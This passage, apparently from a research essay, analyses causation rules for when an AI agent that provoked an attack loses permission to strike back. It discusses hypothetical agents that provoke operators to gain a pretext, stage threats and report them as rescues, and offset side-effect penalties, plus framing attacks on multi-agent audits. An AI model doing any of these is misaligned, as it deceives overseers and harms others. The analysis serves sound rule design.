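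The researchers asked 123 people whether the government caused the workers to attack, made them attack, and was the reason they attacked. The average rating was 5.02 when the government planned the raid and 3.98 when it did not. With 189 people and four different stories, the averages were 5.45 and 3.69. In the last study, about half of 300 participants rated whether the first agent made the second one act, and the average was again higher with a plan (5.27) than without one (3.51). The other half rated whether the situation, such as the food shortage, caused the act, and the plan made no difference. People therefore thought the shortage had the same influence in both versions, but gave the government more causal credit when it had created the shortage on purpose. Under the HP definition, the government's conduct is a cause in both versions if the workers would not have attacked without the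 shortage.

In a study with 78 people, the workers also received less blame on average after a plot (4.35) than after an accident (5.32). An operator might likewise be blamed somewhat less if it turned out that the agent had wanted her to attack, even if she didn't know this at the time.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about provocation. Hungry people who raid a village for food are under much more pressure than an operator with a grievance. And a government that burns its own country's food on purpose has done something far worse than one that burns it by accident, so the higher rating might be a response to the wrongdoing and have little to do with the government's aim. One study does hold the government's conduct fixed. All 334 participants read that the government planned a raid on one village, but in half of the stories the workers raided a different one. The workers received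 slightly less blame when they raided the planned village (3.89 against 4.27), but the study did not measure judgments of causation.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, distinguish between the first agent's possible intentions more carefully. They ran seven experiments, typically with 480 participants each, using six stories. In one, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a nut, which lands in a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man called Cedric. Each experiment adds something to what the tourist or the businessman foresees or intends. The table below shows average ratings from the last three experiments, in the versions where the second agent means to kill.

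| Experiment | What the first agent had in mind | First agent caused the second's act | First agent caused the death | Second agent caused the death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Foresaw the second agent's act but did not intend it | 4.77 | 4.05 | 6.07 |
| 5 | Intended the act but did not foresee the death | 5.27 | 4.95 | 5.70 |
| 6 | Intended the act and foresaw the death | 5.18 | 5.30 | 5.63 |
| 6 | Intended the death, by changing the second agent's surroundings | 5.45 | 6.08 | 5.23 |
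| 7 | Intended the death, by changing the second agent's surroundings | 5.40 | 5.87 | 5.66 |
| 7 | Intended the death, by bypassing the second agent's own thinking | 6.15 | 6.52 | 4.57 |

Comparisons are safest between rows from the same experiment, since each experiment had its own participants. The last row covers cases like a drug that makes the businessman want to kill. Provocation differs because a provoker gives someone a reason to act but leaves the choice to them.

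In the other rows, intention does seem to restore some causal credit to the first agent. In experiment 5, people rated the first agent almost a point higher as a cause of the death when that agent intended the second agent's act than when the agent merely foresaw it. They rated the first agent above the second only when the first agent intended the death itself.

A defence exception depends on whether the agent caused the attack, so the relevant column is the one about causing the second agent's act. Intention made less difference to those ratings, adding about half a point in experiment 5. But the rating was already above the midpoint of 4 when the first agent only foresaw the act. The wording may have raised the ratings, since "caused the businessman to jump up" sounds partly like a reflex to hot coffee.

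In these experiments, unlike in the Sue and Bill example, the first agent prompts the second. When the first agent intended only the second agent's act, the second agent's malice lowered the first agent's rating for the death from 5.63 to 4.95. When the first agent also intended the death, the second agent's malice lowered that rating only from 6.21 to 6.08. An operator's malice would therefore only slightly reduce the causal credit given to an AI agent that planned the whole episode.

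Murray and Lombrozo attribute their results to the way one person's intentions change what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, an agent that wants to be attacked might respond to a failed probe by trying something more annoying, so the attack depends less on luck. If this is why people give a deliberate provoker more credit, their judgments conflict with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which falls when an agent would have kept trying.

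### Where the normality account falls short

The normality account can explain much of this, since it can rank a deliberate provocation as a better cause than a careless one. But it also seems to imply that a deliberate overdose should make the ambulance centre less of a cause of the husband's death, just as Bill's theft made Sue less of a cause. Phillips and Shaw report that Hilton and colleagues, among others, found no such effect in chains of this kind. People gave the second agent the same causal rating whether or not the first had intended the outcome.

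Phillips and Shaw suggest that the difference lies in what the first agent intended. The wife wanted her husband dead but didn't intend the ambulance centre to ignore her call, whereas the government intended the workers to attack. If this is right, people care whether the second act matches the first agent's plan. Ranking acts by how normal they are does not capture this, because a plan to provoke someone is equally wrong whether or not they react as planned.

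The preference for voluntary causes is also a problem for the account, because a voluntary act need not be unusual or break any norm. Defenders could reply that we can easily imagine people choosing differently. That may be true, but it extends the account beyond norms to anything that makes an alternative easy to imagine.

In the experiments on deliberate provocation, the provoker is always a person or an institution. Some of Murray and Lombrozo's stories include a robot, but only as something that acts without intention, like an animal or a falling object. Whether people would likewise judge an AI agent to be more of a cause of an attack it intended to provoke probably depends on whether they think it can intend anything.

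Even a perfect account of these ratings would describe only how people use the word "cause". We can't infer from an average rating of 4.77 out of 7 whether the agent should lose its permission, and there are good reasons for a rule to depart from ordinary usage. If people regard a provocation as less of a cause when the retaliation is worse, a rule based on their judgements would be most lenient towards agents that provoke the most lawless operators. An agent looking for an excuse to intrude would then have a reason to seek out those operators.

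## The baseline: what the agent's act is compared with

A rule that withdraws the defence exception from an agent whose probe caused an attack must specify what the agent would have done instead of probing, because E = 0 says only that it did not probe. The baseline is the alternative conduct with which we compare the agent's actual act, and there are at least five candidates:

- *Inaction from the start.* The agent does nothing from the day its owners deploy it, or they never deploy it.
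- *Inaction from the present step.* Everything up to now stays as it was, and the agent does nothing from here on.
- *The best permissible alternative.* The agent does whatever would have served its purpose best within the rules.
- *The usual policy.* The agent does what it generally does in such situations.
- *An explicit contrast.* The rule names the alternative, so that the causal claim has the form "the probe, rather than this other act, caused the attack".

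The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that courts already rely on explicit contrasts. In a liability case, they ask whether the defendant's breach of duty, rather than the conduct his duty required, caused the damage. Richard Wright, who proposed the NESS test, asks instead whether the wrongful aspect of the conduct contributed to the injury. If a careful driver with an expired licence hits a child who runs into the road, his driving contributed to the injury but the expired licence did not.

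Removing the wrongful aspect of an act doesn't always leave the best permissible alternative. Suppose the probe is wrongful only because it tries services that the rival has not opened to the public. Without that aspect, it would be a scan of the public services, but the agent might have learned more by asking the rival.

### One probe, several answers

Suppose the operator attacks with probability 0.1 if the agent sits idle, 0.2 if it runs a lawful scan, which covers only the public services, and 0.7 if it sends the intrusive probe. Suppose also that the agent sent the probe and the operator attacked.

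| Baseline | Chance of an attack under it | What the probe adds |
|---|---|---|
| Idle from the start | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lawful scan, as the best permissible alternative | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Usual policy, for an agent that always probes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Idle once the attack is under way | 1 | 0 |

An explicit contrast has no row of its own because its figure depends on the alternative that the rule names.

For a particular operator, it often makes no difference whether we compare the probe with idleness or with the scan. Imagine 100 operators who fit these figures, and assume that anyone who would attack an idle agent would also attack after a scan, and that anyone who would attack after a scan would also attack after a probe. Then ten attack whatever the agent does, ten attack after a scan or a probe, fifty attack only after a probe, and thirty attack in none of these cases. If the agent probes them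 all, seventy attack. Under both baselines, the probe made the difference in fifty of these attacks and made no difference in ten. The baselines disagree only about the ten operators who would also have attacked after a lawful scan. There is a good case for clearing the agent when one of them attacks, since she would have attacked over something it was entitled to do. (If the agent chose her because she was so touchy, that is a reason to look at its purpose, not to change the baseline.)

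Using the agent's usual policy as the baseline gives a figure of zero, because the probe is compared with itself. An agent could exploit this by probing everyone, just as it could exploit a normality ordering by making provocation routine. But comparing the agent with its past conduct can reveal provocations that comparing it with an idle agent would miss. Suppose the agent has agreed to pass on any security warnings meant for the rival that reach it by mistake. It does so for years and then stops, and the operator attacks in a rage. The provocation is a failure to act, so comparing the agent with an idle one shows no difference. A safer baseline in such cases is what the agent was supposed to do, as written down beforehand, rather than what it usually did.

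The last row of the table is the baseline that a defence exception is most likely to use by accident. When the agent is deciding whether to disable the rival's machines, the natural comparison is with doing nothing now. The attack is already under way in both cases, so this comparison attributes none of it to the agent. If the baseline resets at every step, the comparison leaves out each provocation as soon as it has led to an attack.

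A normality ordering can hide the same mistake. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that a modeller could take a system's state at some "start time" as the default and treat later changes as atypical. If the start time falls after the probe, the operator's anger is part of the default and her attack is the first atypical change. Choosing a start time before the probe makes the probe atypical too.

A baseline in which the agent was never deployed has the opposite fault, because it makes the agent responsible for everything that followed. Suppose the agent wins a contract in fair competition with the rival, and the operator attacks out of resentment. Without the deployment, she would have had nothing to resent, so this baseline counts an honest bid as a provocation.

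An early baseline can also excuse too much. Suppose the operator would have attacked an idle agent in January over an old dispute. The agent settles the dispute and she drops her plan, but in March the agent provokes her into attacking. If the agent had done nothing all year, the operator would still have attacked, so its conduct as a whole seems to have made no difference.

### Baselines in research on side effects

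AI safety researchers ran into these problems when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide a penalty for side effects into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

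r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for its task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them, and β sets how much the deviation counts.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments laid out in squares. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human while the agent walks to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, in which nobody had eaten the sushi, two of the three measures of deviation led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the human eating it would have been an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The agent had no incentive to interfere when the baseline was what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start, since the human would then have eaten the sushi anyway.

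But using inaction from the start as the baseline created a different problem. In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for removing it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent removed the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so letting it break matched the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The agent that settles a dispute in January and provokes the operator in March does much the same thing.

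The third baseline is stepwise inaction, which compares the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. In the sushi and vase tests, the agent using this baseline neither interfered nor offset. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline from 2019 work by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, who had built on the first version of Krakovna's paper. Krakovna and colleagues also credit Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein with a 2017 definition of inaction, under which nobody ever turns the AI system on.

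Stepwise inaction misses delayed effects, so it needs a correction before it can deal with provocation. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at that step. By the time the vase breaks, it is on the belt in the baseline too, so the agent is never penalized. The correction is to compare two *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The first starts from the state after the agent's act, and the second from the state it would have been in without that act. If the agent has just probed the operator, the chance of an attack is 0.7 in the first rollout and 0.1 in the second, so the agent can be penalized for the difference of 0.6 as soon as it probes, before anyone attacks.

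So a baseline that resets is not a problem if somebody records what each act added at the time. A side-effects penalty does this automatically because it penalises the agent at every step, but under a defence exception, causation is assessed only once an attack has begun. The exception could require comparing each earlier act with an alternative available at that moment and following the consequences up to the attack. The results would also have to be added up, because if an agent irritates the operator in ten small steps, and each raises the chance of an attack by 0.06, the chance goes from 0.1 to 0.7 without any single step looking serious.

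The experiments are only a proof of concept. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has such a model of an operator. They also point out that doing nothing can be a bad baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so a penalty with this baseline doesn't discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an agent is in tense negotiations with the operator, falling silent might be as likely as an insult to provoke an attack, so the insult would seem not to raise the risk. Following the road is a better baseline for the car, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

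Later work still needed a baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) rewarded agents for staying able to complete possible future tasks. This again gave agents a reason to interfere with other people's irreversible actions, so the paper added a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and ignored any task the agent could not have completed under that policy.

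### Default actions and default outcomes

Definitions of harm need a baseline too, since harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action. The harm of an action a that led to outcome y is

h = Σ P(y\* under ā | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}.

Here ā is the default action, y\* is an outcome it might have had, and U is the utility of the affected person. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default action, across all the outcomes that action might have had, given what actually happened. Outcomes that would have left them worse off count as zero, and a parallel formula counts those as benefits.

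Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But if the default is no treatment, the expected harm of the first is 0, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. The expected harm of the second is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated.

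The probe has the same structure. If an attack counts as a loss of 1 and the probe never deters anyone, the probe's expected harm to the company is 0.6 compared with idleness and 0.5 compared with a lawful scan. If the probe does deter some operators, these figures understate the harm. Suppose that five of the ten operators who would attack an idle agent would hold off after a probe. Seventy in a hundred still attack after a probe, so it must provoke sixty-five others. Compared with idleness, the harm is then 0.65 and the benefit 0.05. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility, which is −0.6 here.

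*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. It combines this with a contrastive version of the modified HP definition, which changes only the second condition, by naming both the alternative and its result. For X = x rather than X = x′ to cause φ rather than φ′, setting X to x′ while holding some set of other variables at their actual values must result in φ′, which is incompatible with φ.

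An event harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility for them is lower than both the default utility and the utility of the contrasting outcome.

Beckers and colleagues note that an event is a cause under the ordinary modified definition exactly when it is a cause relative to at least one contrast. This matters when the agent has more than two options. Let E be 0 if the agent is idle, 1 if it runs the lawful scan and 2 if it probes. Suppose the agent probes, and the operator attacks after a scan or a probe but not when the agent is idle. The probe is then a cause of the attack relative to idleness, but not relative to the scan. The ordinary definition counts the probe as a cause because one such contrast is enough, so an accuser can in effect choose the baseline.

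The accuser could also add an option. Suppose an operator would have attacked even if the agent had stayed idle, but a large gift would have placated her. If E can also take the value 3, for sending a gift, the probe becomes a cause of the attack under the ordinary definition, because she would not have attacked if the agent had sent the gift instead. A drafter therefore has to fix the range of alternatives as well as the set of variables.

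Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Bob, the driver, needs 10 seconds to take control, so the self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If its only options were to hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob claims that he would have avoided any injury if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about the alternatives, but it doesn't settle their dispute.

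The two defaults can give different answers about harm. Beckers and colleagues object that, if harm is relative to a default action, nobody can do harm by performing that action. A doctor who gives the standard medicine to a patient with a rare allergy has clearly harmed the patient, but giving that medicine seems to be the default. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a standard of comparison, and that choosing it as the default doesn't imply moral approval. We should compare the medicine with no treatment to learn whether it harmed the patient.

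Judging harm against a default utility alone can count an innocent act as harmful. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, as she is entitled to do. Unknown to her, Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. He has none, so she robs him. Eve surely harmed Bob, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob by keeping her clubs, because he would have been better off with them. If we use default actions instead, we can say that Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is not to rob people, so only Eve harmed him.

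For a defence exception, a default action seems the better choice. Operators might refrain from attacking for many reasons, and an agent that doesn't give them one has not provoked anybody. The objection about the doctor is also much weaker here. If the default is a lawful scan, an agent that runs one is never held to have induced the attack that follows, even though scanning is riskier than doing nothing. This would be a poor account of harm, but it may be what we want from a rule that decides which agents lose a permission.

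However, Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking the question choose the default. In one of their examples, a doctor withholds a treatment that guidelines require, and the patient dies. In another, a passing bystander does nothing for the patient. Neither treats the patient, but the natural default for the doctor is to treat, and for the bystander it is not to. This freedom suits a researcher comparing treatments, but an agent that may use force only if it didn't provoke the attack should not have it, because the agent could choose a default that clears it of provocation.

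### Defences against self-made threats

The timing of the baseline also affects how much credit an agent gets for its defence. Take Halpern and Hitchcock's two bodyguards, who fake a foiled poisoning by adding poison to a drink only once the antidote is in. Let A be 1 if the first bodyguard adds the antidote, P be 1 if the second adds poison, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The equations are

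- P = A
- VS = max(A, 1 − P).

In fact A = 1, P = 1 and VS = 1. If we set A to 0 and hold nothing fixed, there is no poison and the victim survives. But the HP definition lets us hold P at its actual value of 1. Setting A to 0 then gives VS = max(0, 0) = 0, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival. Most people disagree, because the only danger to the victim was the poison, which was part of the same scheme as the antidote.

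The equations have the same form as those for an assassin whose backup would have poisoned the drink if the assassin hadn't. In the assassin's case, we get the right answer, that he caused the death, by holding fixed that the backup didn't act. A definition based only on the equations can't treat the two cases differently.

Holding the poison fixed amounts to using a late baseline. We then ask what would have happened if the antidote had vanished after the second bodyguard added the poison, rather than if the first bodyguard had never added the antidote. The antidote made a great difference compared with this late baseline, but none compared with the first bodyguard leaving the drink alone.

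Richens and colleagues' account can express both comparisons because it can measure an act's effect along some causal paths and ignore others. The antidote's benefit is 1 if we count only its direct path to the victim, and 0 if we also count its effect on the second bodyguard. They argue that neither measure is always right, using two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, she shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They suggest that we judge the theft by its direct effect but the shot by its total effect, because she fired it to prevent the torture. By that reasoning, we should also judge the antidote by its total effect, because the bodyguards added it to bring on the danger it would then avert.

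An AI agent could run the same scheme. Suppose it installs a system that can disable a rival's machines and lets their operator find out. She is alarmed and attacks, the system repels her, and the agent reports that the system saved the network. The report is true if we take the attack as given. But if the agent had never installed the system, there would have been no attack and the network would have been just as safe. The same is true of the probe and the agent's later defence, which together achieved no more than doing nothing would have.

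Halpern and Hitchcock's solution uses their normality ordering, in which a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. The simplest way to apply it is to take 0 as the typical value of both A and P, but this fails. The witness, with poison but no antidote, is then more normal than the actual world, which has both, so the antidote still counts as a cause of the victim's survival.

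They trace the mistake to ranking the values of P as if P did not depend on A. We should instead rank the ways the second bodyguard might respond to the antidote, the least typical being to add poison whether or not there is an antidote. In the actual world, he adds poison only after the antidote. In the witness, there is poison but no antidote, which happens only if he would add poison regardless. So the witness is more normal than the actual world with respect to A but less normal with respect to P. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the witness doesn't count and the antidote is no longer a cause.

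We can also build this ranking into the model by adding a variable I for the second bodyguard's intentions, with the value 0 if they are benign, 1 if deceitful and 2 if murderous. He adds no poison if I = 0, copies A if I = 1, and always adds poison if I = 2. Poison without an antidote would require him either to be deceitful but break his pattern or to be murderous, and both are less typical than what actually happened. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that a modeller can always add variables in this way, but warn that the new variables may not correspond to anything real.

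These intentions play the same role as the operator's response type, so the solution amounts to holding her type fixed instead of her attack. It also gives the right answer when the threat is genuine. If the second bodyguard is murderous, then I = 2 in the actual world, and the witness differs only in that there is no antidote and the victim dies. Since adding an antidote is atypical, the witness is more normal than the actual world, so the antidote counts as having saved the victim.

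This last answer depends on the antidote being unusual. If a careful bodyguard adds it to every drink, its absence is the atypical event, and under the ordering his act doesn't count as a cause of survival even when he foils a real murderer. Halpern and Hitchcock report a reviewer's worry that, on their account, a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. In a related example, a dam holds in exceptionally heavy rain and saves a town. They suggest that what is typical of the dam can depend on the rain, so breaking in such rain would not be atypical. It is less clear how this would help with the careful bodyguard, who adds the antidote whatever the circumstances.

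The two conspirators get no credit under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, even without a ranking, because we can't hold the poison fixed if removing the antidote would change it. But a drafter who adopts this restriction to stop agents from claiming credit for such rescues would also clear any provoker who had a second agent standing by to provoke the attack instead.

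## Attackers who make their attack depend on the agent

Like the agent, an attacker can exploit the defence exception. Suppose the operator wants to attack the company without losing her own machines, and she knows that the agent is not allowed to strike back at an attack that its own conduct caused. Every Monday at noon the agent posts the company's uptime figures, which show how reliably its services ran that week. She writes a script that checks the company's website at one o'clock, attacks if the new figures are there, and otherwise does nothing. The agent posts the figures as usual, and the script attacks.

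Let E now stand for posting the figures. The equation for the attack is A = E, so setting E to 0 gives A = 0. Posting the figures is therefore a but-for cause of the attack, and so a cause under all three HP versions, even though it is entirely innocent. Switching to another definition or adding variables doesn't help, because the operator has put herself in the same row of the table as someone who attacks only if provoked. She is a conditional attacker, someone who plans to attack only if the agent does some particular thing. If the exception depends on causation alone, the agent loses its permission to defend the company.

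The condition hardly hinders her, because she chose an act that the agent performs every week. But it must be genuine. If she would have attacked by hand on finding no figures, the posting made no difference to whether she attacked. Announcing "I did this because you posted your figures" therefore isn't enough to show that the condition is genuine. A script that runs while she is asleep is more convincing evidence.

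Extortion has the same structure. If someone threatens to attack unless a company pays her, and would keep her word, the company's refusal is a but-for cause of her attack. Yet hardly anyone would say that the company provoked the attack by refusing to pay.

Comparing the agent's act with the best permissible alternative avoids both results, since the agent was entitled to post the figures and to refuse. But that comparison also clears an agent that picks a permissible act because it hopes for an attack. Any rule that protects the agent from conditional attackers has to set a boundary between that agent and one that merely does what it is entitled to do. Computer security researchers have faced the same difficulty in deciding which of several rule-breakers to blame.

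### Provocation among rule-breakers

*Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) studies protocols, which are sets of rules for how each party to a computer system should behave. A hospital's protocol might require two doctors to sign certain requests for patients' files. A party deviates if it runs a program other than the one the protocol assigns it. When something goes wrong, such as an unauthorised request going through, the aim is to name the parties whose deviations caused it. Blaming everyone who deviated would be unfair, because many deviations are harmless, and impractical, because many are invisible.

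On their account, a set of parties S caused a failure if it meets three conditions:

1. The failure happened, and every party in S deviated.
2. If all the other deviating parties had kept to the rules, the deviations of S could still have produced the failure.
3. No smaller set of parties meets the first two conditions.

The verdict is the collection of all such sets. If two parties each hold half of a secret and both leak their halves, the verdict contains the pair as one set, because neither leak was enough alone. If two parties carry out separate attacks that are each enough, the verdict contains each party as its own set. The HP definition groups them the opposite way, counting each leak as a cause by itself and the two separate attacks only as a joint cause. This is because it tests which changes would have prevented the outcome, whereas these conditions test which deviations were enough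 to produce it. Künnemann and colleagues note that each kind of answer can be translated into the other.

The second condition also requires the parties in S to take the same steps in the imagined case as they really took. An example from the earlier paper *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) shows why. A doctor and the chief of medicine collude to get an improper request approved. The doctor could have made the request by a different route, without the chief. If the imagined case could use that route, the doctor would count as the only cause, although the two of them did it together. Separating Tuesday's retaliation from Friday's planned attack serves a similar purpose.

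A protocol provides accountability if a judge who sees only the public record can always reach the correct verdict. The verdict must be correct for every combination of deviations that could have produced that record.

Suppose one party attacks if it receives the message "go" and otherwise follows the rules. A second party breaks the rules by sending "go", and the first party attacks. There would have been no attack if either party had kept to the rules. The correct verdict names the two parties as a pair.

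In a contrasting case, the attacker needs no prompting and the second party does nothing wrong, and the correct verdict names the attacker alone. If "go" was sent privately in the first case, the public record is the same in both, so any verdict the judge bases on it is wrong in one of them. An attacker who acted alone can therefore claim it was provoked, and a real provoker can deny involvement.

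Künnemann and colleagues conclude that no nontrivial protocol can provide full accountability unless all communication is public. Ensuring that all of it is public is hard, because a web server can never be sure that two of its clients aren't communicating elsewhere. If the attacker could prove that it had been waiting for "go", it would be reasonable to hold the sender accountable too, so the result doesn't come from an oddity in their definition.

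In the network example, the probe is in the operator's logs, so there is no secret message. But Künnemann and colleagues point out in the slides for their paper that the judge is equally unable to decide if nobody knows the attacker's program, which is usually the case with a human operator. The impossibility result concerns a judge who must be right in every possible case, though, and a court can accept the more probable explanation.

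### Three ways to settle for less

A judge who cannot tell the two explanations apart can consider only the simplest ones. Künnemann and colleagues examine three versions of this policy, each with a different definition of simplicity.

The judge could choose the explanation that yields the least demanding verdict. "The attacker did it" follows logically from "the attacker and the sender did it together", so the judge blames only the attacker. The sender escapes blame, but the judge still blames at least one member of every group that jointly caused the failure. That member then has an incentive to produce evidence against the others. Künnemann and colleagues show that this method can fail when the groups overlap. Suppose any two of three servers can approve a false certificate, and all three do so. Ordinarily, every pair of servers is a cause. But if the third server had been secretly set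 to approve the certificate only if the other two did, the correct verdict would name only those two. Any of the three servers could be the one set up this way, so the judge can't tell which verdict is correct.

Alternatively, the judge could assume that deviating parties sent each other nothing during the episode and shared as few secrets as possible beforehand. This works in the example of the three servers, since a server that receives nothing from the others can't wait for them. It stops working if an honest party relays the information, for example by publishing a running tally of approvals, because the third server can then wait for the tally to reach two.

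This assumption also removes the guarantee that someone from every guilty group is blamed. Suppose a sender must send the same number to a referee and to a partner, who passes it on to the referee. The sender sends them different numbers, and the partner has secretly planned to pass on a wrong number if it receives the right one. Either deviation alone would have given the referee two numbers that didn't match, so both the sender and the partner are causes. But the judge can explain the mismatch by supposing that only the partner deviated, in which case the sender escapes blame.

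The most drastic simplification is to assume that no deviating party's program contains an "if", so the judge treats every attack as unconditional. Künnemann and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to assuming that a single adversary controls all the deviating parties, which is how most tools for checking protocols work. A single adversary doesn't need to signal itself to attack, so provocation can't arise. This assumption allowed Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes to verify accountability automatically for real systems such as Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They acknowledge that it makes the method less general. The assumption can also let a guilty group escape blame entirely, as in the referee example.

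Künnemann, Garg and Backes recommend the version without conditionals when accountability serves only as a deterrent. They are more cautious about using it in court, where damages may depend on how many people were at fault.

A defence exception needs even more caution, because all three methods resolve the "go" example by treating the attacker as if it had acted alone. This is a reasonable way to avoid punishing someone who may have done nothing, but if a reviewer applied it to the agent and the operator, an agent that had provoked her would keep its permission whenever the evidence was ambiguous. Under the version without conditionals, a reviewer could never find provocation, because "attack if probed" is a conditional.

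### Agents that keep the rules

In this framework, the judge never blames a party that kept the rules. This follows from the first condition, and Künnemann and colleagues prove that it still holds under all three simplifications. So the operator's script doesn't shift any blame. Posting uptime figures breaks no rule, so the agent is not part of the verdict, however closely her attack depends on those figures.

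However, this protection depends on how well the rules are chosen. Suppose the agent must post its figures by noon but posts them five minutes late, and the operator's script attacks only when the figures are late. The agent has deviated from the rules, and the attack would not have happened if it hadn't. The verdict is therefore the agent and the operator as a pair, even though posting late is a trivial fault unrelated to security. Conversely, if no rule forbids the probe, the framework clears an agent that probed the operator on purpose to make her attack, which is the original gap in the defence exception.

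*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a preprint from August, applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents and robots whose joint decisions cause harm. In this system, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and a sealed record makes later tampering detectable. An auditing program discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It tests the remaining commands with the modified HP definition and grades them by degree of responsibility, then re-runs the incident without each alleged cause to check the result. The audit finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and its conduct was a cause of the harm.

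Du and Chen describe two ways to frame an innocent agent without forging anything. In the "conditioning" attack, a group member's policy is to issue a harmful command if the victim sends its usual message, and to behave properly otherwise. As with the operator's script, the harm then really does depend on the victim's message, so the message is a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, and re-running the incident confirms it.

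In the other method, "inevitability rigging", the framer takes a harm that would have happened whatever the victim did and removes the backup causes, so that the harm depends on the victim. In the paper's simulated facility, the victim sends a robot along a permitted route while another party breaks the speed limit. The framer was expected to send a second robot down the same corridor, which would have made a collision inevitable. Instead, the framer does something harmless, so the collision depends on the victim's choice of route. The framer's change isn't a cause of the collision, which would have happened anyway, but it is a cause of the collision's dependence on the victim.

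An operator can also make her attack depend on the agent. Suppose she has decided to attack on Monday whatever the agent does, and then adds the condition that the agent must have posted its figures. Her attack is no more likely than before, but she has moved from the row of operators who always attack to the row of those who attack only if provoked, so the posting is now a cause. She can therefore take away the agent's permission by making her plan slightly less aggressive.

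Three of Du and Chen's theorems bear on this:

- *Theorem 1.* The audit never finds an agent culpable if its own recorded conduct complied with its duties, whatever the others do. Each duty must be checkable from the agent's own messages and the information it received, so another agent's accusations don't count as evidence of a breach.
- *Theorem 2.* If other agents' departures from a declared standard of conduct increase a compliant agent's responsibility, the audit can produce a certificate that identifies a smallest set of departures responsible for the increase. It then grades the framers in the same way as any other cause.
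- *Theorem 4.* If agents that comply with their duties can still make honest mistakes, no standard of this kind can both pass all compliant conduct and catch every wrong output that causes harm.

The first of these is nearly true by definition, since the audit requires a breach before it finds anyone culpable. Du and Chen themselves call it "sound by careful construction". It is useful because it shows that the rest of the system doesn't undermine the requirement.

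Theorem 2 is more surprising because it applies actual causation to the attack's dependence on the agent, rather than to the attack itself. In the uptime example, the event to explain is that the attack happened and would not have happened without the posting. If we replace the operator's script with the declared standard, which is not to attack, this event no longer occurs. Her script is therefore a cause of the attack's dependence on the agent. But the same reasoning applies to an operator whom the agent deliberately enraged. If she had met the standard and ignored the probe, there would have been no attack that depended on it. Theorem 2 separates the two cases by covering only victims who complied with their duties, so someone must already have decided whether probing is a breach.

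The proof of Theorem 4 uses an honest mistake that causes harm. No standard can both pass all compliant conduct and catch every harmful error, because it would have to both pass and reject that mistake. A similar limit seems to apply to provocation. An agent can follow every rule and still enrage someone with an unlucky choice of words, so no list of duties could catch all such cases without also counting some obedient agents as violators.

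### Assumptions and tests

The guarantees rest on three assumptions: investigators can re-run the system exactly, all influence between the parties passes through recorded channels, and nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign messages. The second assumption rules out the private "go" message, so Audita does not overturn the impossibility result. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination off the record, the audit missed 0.157 of the responsibility but never assigned anyone too much. The first assumption is a poor fit for provoked attacks, because investigators can't re-run the operator, though they might be able to re-run the operator's script.

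Du and Chen's main test used language models to solve school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and calculated each method's error by adding up, across the parties, the differences between the responsibility it assigned and the correct amount. Audita's error was 0.170 when it was given the right answer to each problem and 0.159 when it wasn't. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for a method based on Shapley values. Without its duties, Audita had an error of 0.408.

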